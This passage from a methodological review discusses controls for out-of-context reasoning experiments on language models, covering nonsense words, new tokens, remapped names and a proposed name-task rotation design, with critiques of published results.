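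The team wrote 2,200 short articles in this vocabulary and fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on them. For comparison, they put all or a large sample of the articles in the prompt of a model without the fine-tuning. The test questions covered reworded facts, reversals ("abmes include gruds") and syllogisms (gruds are abmes, abmes are rony, so gruds are rony). The hardest questions were about held-out categories, for which the articles gave only the parent category, so the model had to infer everything else.

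To prevent a model from succeeding just by recognising which words tended to appear in a given kind of sentence, the wrong answers used words that fit the same pattern. If the correct answer was "gruds are rony", a wrong option might be "gruds are zept", where "zept" correctly described something else in the data.

Two simpler datasets tested separate comparisons (such as "femp are more dangerous than glon") and syllogisms. The team also reused an older set of fictional celebrities with ordinary names like Daphne Barrington.

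| Test | After fine-tuning | With the facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, reversed | Near zero | Near the maximum |
| Nonsense comparisons, reversed | Lower than with the facts in the prompt | Relatively low |
| Nonsense syllogisms | Somewhat above chance | Much better |
| Hierarchy, reworded facts | Slightly lower than with the facts in the prompt | Slightly better |
| Hierarchy, reversals | Somewhat above chance | Substantially better |
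| Hierarchy, syllogisms | Well below the score with the facts in the prompt | Much better |
| Hierarchy, held-out categories | Poor | Hardly better |

Untrained Gemini was near chance on the celebrities, the comparisons and the separate syllogisms, so the questions didn't give the answers away.

The near-zero score for the celebrities is strange because random guessing among the four names offered would score 25%. Lampinen and colleagues explain that the fine-tuned model always picked names that had appeared at the end of a training sentence, whatever the description. The correct names had appeared only at the beginning. The training format therefore pushed the score below chance, and the result doesn't show whether the model had learned any link from the description back to Daphne Barrington. A fairer test would offer only names that had appeared at the beginning.

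Nonsense nouns also leave words like "all" and "include" unchanged. After training on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z", a model may assign a high probability to "All X include Z" only because the sentences look alike. Lampinen and colleagues suggest this may partly explain the modest success on syllogisms, and point out that the same pattern gives wrong answers for most other forms. For example, "Some X include Z" does not follow from "Some X include Y" and "Some Y include Z".

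A model can also use other facts in the hierarchy to reach an answer. For example, having read that eagles have wings may help it reverse "birds include eagles". The held-out categories remove most of that help, and performance on them was poor even with the facts in the prompt. The fine-tuned model's success on the easier questions may therefore be partly due to related facts, as well as the two that the syllogism needs.

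All these results come from one older family of models. On some questions, including syllogisms, a smaller version of Gemini did worse with the facts in the prompt than after fine-tuning, so putting the facts in the prompt is not always better.

### Tokens that no text has ever contained

Even a nonsense word can carry some associations from pretraining. A model may split "glon" into "gl" and "on", which both appear in thousands of other words. *Out-of-Context Relational Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by adding new tokens to the vocabularies of two small Llama models and Mistral 7B.

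A model stores a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and this list is how the token enters the network. The team gave each new token a random list, scaled to the usual size. Since the token had never occurred in any text, the model had no associations with it. The team then trained the new embeddings and froze everything else:

choose **e**₁, …, **e**ₙ to minimise the error on the training questions, with all the old weights fixed.

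Llama 3 8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers, so training ten new tokens changes about 41,000 numbers and leaves the other eight billion or so fixed. This limits the drift that complicated the Pangolin results, because a prompt without any new tokens gets exactly the same reply as before training. The team repeated each experiment ten times with new random embeddings.

The training data consisted of yes-or-no questions about the relations "smaller than", "equal to" and "proper subset of". Some questions began "Is it wrong that…", so that always answering yes wouldn't work.

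In the first version, the training data contained only the minimum facts the model needed. For "smaller than", these were that the first token is smaller than the second, the second smaller than the third, and so on up to the tenth. Every training statement was true, and Llama 3 8B learned to accept almost any statement. It got 97% to 99% of the longer chains right, but it correctly rejected reversed statements only 1% of the time and statements that a token is smaller than itself only 9% of the time.

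In the second version, Shaki and colleagues held out one rule at a time and trained on examples of the others, most of which included false statements. The last column below shows the score of a model that ignores the tokens and answers "true" as often as it appeared in the training data.

| Held-out rule | Llama 3 8B | Ignoring the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is smaller than itself | 58% | 50% |
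| If a is smaller than b, b is not smaller than a | 12% to 97% | 18% |
| "Smaller than" carries along a chain | 55% to 90% | 50% |
| Everything equals itself | 98% | 44% |
| If a equals b, b equals a | 62% to 72% | 50% |
| "Equals" carries along a chain | 45% to 57% | 50% |
| Nothing is a proper subset of itself | 45% | 68% |
| If a is a proper subset of b, b is not one of a | 65% to 94% | 57% |
| "Proper subset" carries along a chain | 63% to 68% | 50% |

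The 98% score, the highest reported without a range, is the least informative. The test combines new tokens with the familiar words "equal to", and a model can answer "Is this equal to itself?" about any token, trained or untrained. Scoring the tokens with their random starting embeddings would show how much of the 98% the model could achieve before those embeddings were trained.

When two tokens were neighbours in the "smaller than" order, Llama correctly rejected the reversed statement only 12% of the time. It had apparently learned that the two tokens went with "smaller than", but not which came first. Ignoring order in this way would still give the right answer for "equals", where reversals are true. Shaki and colleagues argue that their success with "equals" shows that the reversal curse comes from the ambiguity of the word "is". But their questions contain both names, so a model could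 pass by merely recognising the pair. The usual test of the reversal curse requires the model to produce one of the names itself.

### Why distant tokens were easier to compare

Llama compared tokens more accurately when they were further apart in the order, even though the chain of reasoning was longer. People do the same with numbers, and Shaki and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to represent size approximately.

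There is a duller explanation. In the training statements for the chain test, the last token is never smaller than anything, and nothing is ever smaller than the first. A model could learn this about the two end tokens without learning the order of the other eight. End tokens also make up more of the pairs as the distance grows. Suppose that a model is right 90% of the time when a pair includes an end token and otherwise guesses:

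| Steps apart | Pairs with an end token | Predicted accuracy | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 of 8 | 60% | 61% |
| 3 | 2 of 7 | 61% | 55% |
| 4 | 2 of 6 | 63% | 61% |
| 5 | 2 of 5 | 66% | 65% |
| 6 | 2 of 4 | 70% | 65% |
| 7 | 2 of 3 | 77% | 76% |
| 8 | 2 of 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 9 | 1 of 1 | 90% | 90% |

The 90% is fitted to the last two rows, but the other six follow from counting pairs. Mistral's scores also rise, but fit less well. These results show that training data can create a cue even if the tokens had no associations at the start. They don't prove that Llama learned only about the ends, but scoring those pairs separately would settle it.

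In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), the published version of the study, Shaki and colleagues take the arrangement of the learned embeddings as a sign of real relational understanding. For "smaller than", the averaged embeddings line up in order, much as Llama's embeddings of ordinary numbers do. However, the plot showing this comes from models whose training included the longer chains, so the whole order was already explicit in the training data.

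They also report that trained tokens mostly do better than ordinary letters whose facts are given in the prompt. That comparison favours the tokens, because the prompt contained only the minimum facts, while the best trained tokens also had examples of the other rules. When both have only the minimum facts, Llama averages 45% over the nine rules with trained tokens and about 58% with the prompt, which agrees better with what Lampinen and colleagues found.

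### Poor learning or a lost shortcut?

Lampinen and colleagues have direct evidence that nonsense is harder for a model. When they replaced the fictional celebrities' names with nonsense and put all the facts in the prompt, accuracy fell significantly. The model had nothing to memorise, so the nonsense names made the facts themselves harder to use. Because the celebrities were fictional, their original names also offered no obvious shortcut whose loss could explain the drop.

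A drop after renaming is therefore ambiguous. A separate recall test helps, in which experimenters ask for the trained fact itself in new words and compare that score with the score for the inference. Here are two invented cases:

| Names | Recalls the trained fact | Draws the conclusion | Conclusions per recalled fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 95% | 57% | 60% |
| Nonsense, case A | 50% | 30% | 60% |
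| Nonsense, case B | 95% | 30% | 32% |

The conclusion score is the same in both nonsense cases. In case A, the model learned fewer facts but uses them as well as before, so poorer learning explains the whole drop. In case B, it learned the facts as well as before, so the drop must have another cause.

A two-hop question needs both facts, so the fair comparison is

two-hop accuracy / (recall of the first fact × recall of the second).

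For Russ and Hay this ratio is 0/(1 × 1), or zero, and poor recall can't explain it. The recall questions were the same ones used in training, so the models may have memorized the answers. But they could also use the facts in new questions when they could write out the intermediate step, so they had learned more than fixed sentences.

The reworded facts in the nonsense hierarchy serve the same purpose. Fine-tuned Gemini did slightly worse on them than Gemini with the documents in its prompt, so poorer learning explains some of the gap. But the gap was much larger for reversals and syllogisms, and poorer learning alone doesn't easily explain that difference.

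Lampinen and colleagues also had a model write rewordings and consequences of the training documents, then added these to the fine-tuning data. Accuracy rose, often above what the model achieved when given the facts in the prompt. Since the added sentences must have included many of the tested conclusions, this is a weak test of inference. But it shows that Gemini could learn "abmes include gruds" when the training data included that fact explicitly, so the words were not too strange to store.

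Shaki and colleagues' accuracy tables cover only the held-out questions, which makes the low scores harder to interpret. If a model has learned each link with 80% probability, it has all the links for a three-step chain only 51% of the time.

Even case B doesn't prove that the model lost a shortcut. The model may recall a fact perfectly and still be unable to use it, as Llama did with Hay's birthplace. A further test could make the nonsense word familiar by teaching the model many unrelated facts about gruds before the ones under test. If the score recovered while recall stayed the same, unfamiliarity would have been the problem, because the extra facts couldn't have restored a shortcut from pretraining.

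Another option is to keep the words familiar and invent the rule. In a preliminary experiment, Lampinen and colleagues made up an operation similar to the derivative that turns *b*ˣ into *x*ᵇ and "sin" into "meep". They wanted a procedure that the model couldn't match to one it already knew. Byrnes thought that kind of matching had happened with x − 176. Gemini did about as well on new combinations of the rules as on those it had trained on.

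However, the team scored answers by how much their text overlapped with the correct answer. The rule turns *u* × *v* into *v* × *u* plus another term, so a model that only swapped the two factors would get partial credit. Counting only completely correct answers would show how much of the rule Gemini had learned.

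## Swapped names and remapped labels

Nonsense words remove old associations, but they can also make the facts harder to learn. Another control keeps the familiar words but changes how they are paired. Suppose everyone in Paris speaks Mandarin and everyone in Berlin speaks French. The words are as easy to read as before and the task has the same structure, but the model's pretraining now favours the wrong answers. A remapped label is a name or answer that experimenters deliberately attach to a different meaning.

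A pretrained link can't explain why a model gives the remapped answer. If the model gives the old answer instead, experimenters learn something about how strong that link was.

### Parisians who speak Mandarin

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, fine-tuned five models with seven to nine billion parameters on sentences about 100 invented people with ordinary names, such as Daniel Gray. In one version, 20 people lived in each of five cities. The training data also gave the language spoken by four people in each city. For the other 16, it gave only the city, and the models had to supply the language.

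In that version, each city had its real language, so people in Paris spoke French. A second version used the same cities and languages but gave every city a wrong language. Three more versions paired things with no real connection, such as a person's country of birth and a programming language.

For each test person, the team ranked ten candidate answers by probability: the five languages and the five cities, or their equivalents. A score of 0 means that the right answer came first, and 3 means that three others came ahead of it. These are the averages over three training runs:

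| Model | City and real language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and disliked colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

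Ranking ten answers at random would give an average rank of 4.5, but 2 is a better baseline. A model might learn only that people speak languages, not cities, and rank the five languages first, in the same order for everyone. Each language is right for the same number of people, so this model would average (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/5 = 2, whichever language it preferred. To score reliably below 2, a model has to rank the answers differently for different people. The team assigned the groups of people to cities at random, so the names are unlikely to explain that difference.

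Of the 20 scores for wrong or unrelated pairings, 17 are below 2 and 10 are below 1. Some of the higher scores could easily be chance, because the team tried six learning rates for each model and pairing and reported whichever did best on the test. One example is OLMo's score of 1.84 for colours, which has a standard error of 0.23. But most of the models clearly learned most of the arbitrary pairings from four examples each.

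The near-perfect scores for real languages aren't spurious either. The fact that Parisians speak French is background knowledge, but nothing about the name Daniel Gray suggests Paris.

The first two columns differ only in their pairings, so comparing them shows how much the background knowledge helped. It made little difference for Gemma. Mistral went from a perfect score to one that shows no sign of learning. Qwen did worse still, though its standard error of 2.33 means that its three runs must have differed enormously. Huang and colleagues suggest that new facts are easier to learn when they agree with pretrained knowledge, which fits the earlier evidence on half-known facts. It is less clear that facts contradicting an old link are harder to learn than facts with no previous link, because without Qwen, the wrong languages average 1.20 and the disliked colours 1.39.

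Llama may have learned a good deal despite its average rank of 1.18 for wrong languages. A model that put French first and Mandarin second for every Parisian would score exactly 1. It would have learned the remapping, yet its top answer would be wrong every time. A model that was right about half the people and badly wrong about the rest could have the same average. Counting how often the old language came first would distinguish the two.

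### One mechanism for inference and hallucination?

Huang and colleagues argue that a single associative mechanism produces both correct inferences and hallucinations. On this account, a model links two items that occurred with the same people, whether or not the items are otherwise related. It therefore concludes that someone in Paris codes in Java in the same way that it concludes that someone in Paris speaks French.

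Their best evidence comes from a tiny one-layer network that they trained from scratch on arbitrary symbols. The training data covered 20 pairs of facts and implications, with four "people" for each pair, but included the implication for only one of the four. The network still learned to predict the implication for the other three. Because it had no pretraining, prior associations could not explain the result.

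Whether this worked depended on a detail of the network. Part of it multiplies the input by a table of weights, W. Experimenters can train W directly or write it as a product of two tables,

W = W_O W_Vᵀ,

and train those. Both versions can represent the same functions, and both fitted the training data perfectly, but only the product generalised. Training W directly favours the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which gives a person's untrained implications no weight at all. Training the product favours a small nuclear norm, a measure that is low when a few shared patterns account for the whole table. People with the same city then tend to share a language too.

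For the product version, Huang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the right implication beats every wrong answer by at least

min(√(m_train/m_test), 1),

where m_train people per group have a known implication and m_test do not. Known answers win by at least 1 on the same scale. With four known and 16 unknown, as in the experiment with language models, the bound is √(4/16) = 0.5. With one known and 19 unknown it is still 0.23. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the fact and the implication are causally related.

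So a network can learn arbitrary links from very few examples without knowing anything about the world. But the proof covers only one layer with fixed attention, and the argument that much larger models use the same mechanism is based on their similar behavior. A large model might also have a separate way of recalling that Parisians speak French, which would help explain the gap between the first two columns.

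"Hallucination" is also a debatable word for the arbitrary cases. Suppose the model has seen four people born in Brazil, and all four code in Assembly. Assembly is then the best guess from that data for what Daniel Gray, also born in Brazil, codes in. Stating the guess as a fact would be a mistake, but ranking ten answers doesn't show whether the model would do that.

Success on an arbitrary mapping therefore rules out a pretrained link but doesn't show that the model inferred anything. Researchers could test for inference by adding a training fact that explains the pattern away, such as that the four Brazilians all work for a company that uses only Assembly. A model that had inferred something about Brazilians should then become less sure about Daniel Gray, who works elsewhere, while a model that had only associated Brazil with Assembly should not.

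The team repeated the experiment with 500 real people, ten birthplaces and ten randomly paired sports, giving the sport for half the people. With ten sports, the baseline for a fixed order of preference rises to 4.5. Gemma scored 0.68, Mistral 1.36, OLMo 1.41 and Qwen 3.30, so the models learned the pairings to varying degrees even though they might already have known something about the people. Llama scored 2.29, but its published standard error of 4.26 is larger than any three ranks with that average could produce, so one of the figures is probably a misprint. The question format and number of examples changed along with the names, so the experiment can't show how much the real names mattered.

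### How strongly a name pulls

Two papers from 2026 measured the effect of a name more directly. They show how large that effect can be, but neither tests out-of-context reasoning, because both put the evidence in the prompt.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to predict numbers from a few examples. One task was to estimate how far a beam bends, which depends much more on the beam's depth than on its width. In every example the depth and width were equal, so the models could tell which column was which only from the column names. The test questions used unequal values.

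The team scored the predictions on a scale from +1 to −1. A score of +1 meant they followed the formula with the names as first assigned, and −1 meant they followed it with the two columns' roles exchanged. Across 25 tasks, swapping the names lowered the score in 92% of comparisons and reversed its sign in 69%. With neutral descriptions instead of names, the median score was zero.

Next, the team replaced some examples with ones that contradicted the names. They defined the prior weight as

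(T_named − T_unnamed) / (1 − T_unnamed),

where each *T* is the score under that condition. The denominator is the distance from the unnamed prediction to complete agreement with the names, and the numerator is how much of that distance the names covered. When all five examples contradicted the names, the typical score was −0.24 with names and −0.86 without, so the weight was

(−0.24 + 0.86) / (1 + 0.86) = 0.62/1.86 = 0.33.

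The names were worth a third of the distance, even though every example was against them.

The prior weight varied widely around this average. Across the 12 tasks in this part of the study, it ranged from 0.17, for a formula about bending, to 1.00, for one about the strength of soil. On the soil task, giving the model five examples that all contradicted the prior made no difference. Across models, the weight ranged from 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash. A researcher who finds a set of names harmless on one model therefore can't assume they are harmless on another.

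For four of the five models, a contradictory example moved the log-odds by about the same amount whether or not the columns had names, so the names changed only the starting log-odds. This partly supports treating a name cue as a constant in the log-odds, as in the calculations about Fritz and TechNews. It also means enough evidence can outweigh a name. When Ma and colleagues used 20 examples, the prior weight fell towards zero as more of the examples contradicted the names.

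*Deneb-Vritra*, the earlier test of option names against descriptions, also shows how training can change a name's pull. The experimenters fine-tuned the model on 2,818 synthetic questions, such as which department should handle a message. The training taught no facts for later recall, since each question came with its own descriptions. In some versions they added copies of the questions with altered names. Here is what each version followed once they had moved the names to other descriptions:

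| Training | Followed the name | Followed the description |
|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 52.7% | 29.8% |
| Ordinary names | 58.8% | 33.1% |
| Ordinary names, plus copies with neutral names | 51.6% | 41.0% |
| Ordinary names, plus copies with names on the wrong descriptions | 6.8% | 87.2% |
| Ordinary names, plus both kinds of copy | 10.9% | 82.0% |

The rise from 52.7% to 58.8%, which earlier looked like a slight increase in reliance on names, is not dependable. Three repeats of the same training gave 54.6%, 47.8% and 55.8%.

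The difference between neutral and misplaced names is much larger. A model trained on options called A and B has to use the descriptions for those questions, but it gets no examples in which a meaningful name is wrong. Training with misplaced names provides those examples. If the same holds for out-of-context tests, which nobody has shown, then random codenames would keep a cue out of one experiment without making the model less likely to rely on a suggestive name in the next.

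Training with misplaced names didn't remove the tendency to follow names either. The experimenters trained another model with both kinds of copy but left out two kinds of question. It followed the name 9% of the time on the kinds of question it had trained on and 27% of the time on the two left out. When they stopped models trained this way from reading the descriptions at a certain stage of processing, name-following returned to 56–58%. The names were still influencing the models' answers, but the descriptions had been overriding that influence.

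### The choice of replacement words

A remapping also brings in whatever the new words mean. The renamed block-stacking puzzles in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* are the clearest case. This is a selection of the results for QwQ-32B:

| Words for "pick up", "put down", "stack" and "unstack" | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original words | 0.96 |
| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 0.65 |
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 0.48 |
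| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 0.29 |
| chop, serve, season, taste | 0.27 |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 0.07 |
| open, close, connect, disconnect | 0.05 |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 0.05 |

The paper's headline range of 0.05 to 0.47 excludes the result for random strings and, narrowly, the 0.48 result. An experimenter who tried only random strings would report that renaming lowered the model's score by 31 points, compared with 91 points for gardening words.

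"Tltezi" and "flixate" are equally meaningless, yet the model scored more than twice as high with one set of words as with the other. It recognised the puzzle behind the random strings and solved it in about 2,000 tokens, while the other versions typically took 15,000 to 20,000. The experimenters suspect that a version of the renamed puzzle was in the model's training data. If so, a published control had become a cue, which is also the concern with Pangolin.

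The results only partly support their conclusion that words from a coherent domain are the hardest to reinterpret. Gardening words fit, but cooking words are just as coherent and did about as well as nonsense. Reversed meanings don't explain the pattern either, since "open" and "close", which aren't reversed, did no better than "release" for picking up and "grasp" for putting down. Each version also renamed five conditions, such as whether a block is clear, so the tests can't isolate the effect of any one word. The practical solution is to use several sets of replacements and report the spread of results.

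In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) used only pronounceable nonsense words as replacement names. Their test gives a model general rules, then adds new facts one at a time and checks whether the model withdraws a conclusion when it should. A program generated the names from common letter patterns and discarded real English words. They argue that with such names, a model can answer correctly only by reasoning about the facts in the prompt.

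That claim is too strong. One of their three sample names for a kind of tool is "Atool", though this does little harm when the prompt says it's a tool anyway. Cues in the wording and the order of the questions matter more, and nonsense names fix neither. Once a conclusion had been refuted, Llama 3.1 70B labelled further negative-sounding but irrelevant statements as weakening it 84% of the time. Question order had a larger effect. When Gemma 4 31B first had to say whether a conclusion it had accepted still held, it correctly labelled 97% of the facts that weakened that conclusion, but only 26% when the labelling question came first.

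Sadhu and colleagues' program accepts any kind of name, so it can produce the same problem with nonsense names and with real ones. Comparing results on the two versions is the right way to find out whether names matter for a given task, since the answer for block-stacking may not apply to other tasks.

### Rotating four names through four tasks

Out-of-context tests could use the same approach by re-pairing names and tasks systematically. Suppose that experimenters want to teach a model about four chatbots. One answers in German, one in capitals, one in a single word, and one with a question. All four tasks use the same everyday requests, so the input can't give the task away. The experimenters train four models, each from the same starting point, and move every name on by one task each time:

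| Name | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fritz | German | Capitals | One word | Question |
| Pangolin | Capitals | One word | Question | German |
| Albatross | One word | Question | German | Capitals |
| Raccoon | Question | German | Capitals | One word |

Every name gets every task once. Here are some invented success rates, with the log-odds in brackets:

| Name | German | Capitals | One word | Question |
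|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fritz | 90% (2.2) | 73% (1.0) | 50% (0.0) | 50% (0.0) |
| Pangolin | 35% (−0.6) | 80% (1.4) | 60% (0.4) | 60% (0.4) |
| Albatross | 20% (−1.4) | 65% (0.6) | 40% (−0.4) | 40% (−0.4) |
| Raccoon | 27% (−1.0) | 73% (1.0) | 50% (0.0) | 50% (0.0) |

German is the hardest task, since every name except Fritz scores lowest on it. The first run alone would make it look like the easiest, with 90% for German, 80% for capitals, 50% for questions and 40% for one word.

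To separate the influences, treat each log-odds figure as a sum:

log-odds = overall average + name effect + task effect + pairing effect.

Pangolin scores 0.8 above Albatross on every task, a name effect that might arise because Pangolin is shorter. For every name but Fritz, German is 2.0 below capitals, which is a task effect. On German, the other three names average −1.0 and Fritz scores 2.2, a difference of 3.2. On the other three tasks, Fritz's average is the same as that of the other names. So the 3.2 is specific to the combination of Fritz and German, and it multiplies the odds of success by about 25.

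The old association might be producing German by itself, or it might have made the fact about Fritz easier to learn. To tell which, the experimenters should record all four behaviours for all four names in every run, which gives 64 rates instead of 16. In runs 2 to 4, another chatbot is the German speaker. If Fritz still answers in German in those runs, and does so more often than the other chatbots given different tasks, the association produces German without the fact. If Fritz answers in German only in run 1, the association helped the model learn the fact.

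With 100 prompts, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 0.2 in log-odds, so an effect of 3.2 would be obvious, but one of 0.3 would be hard to distinguish from noise. Training runs also vary, and each pairing occurs in only one of the four, so one bad run could look like four pairing effects. Repeating the rotation with new random seeds addresses this problem.

This rotation doesn't control for which facts the model learns together. The model always learns that Fritz answers in German alongside the fact that Pangolin answers in capitals, and the two might interfere. With four names and four tasks, experimenters can draw up three different rotations, 12 runs in all, so that each name-task pairing appears in three runs and shares exactly one run with each of the nine pairings it can be combined with. They only have to swap the names in sentences they have already written, so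 the extra runs mostly take computing time.
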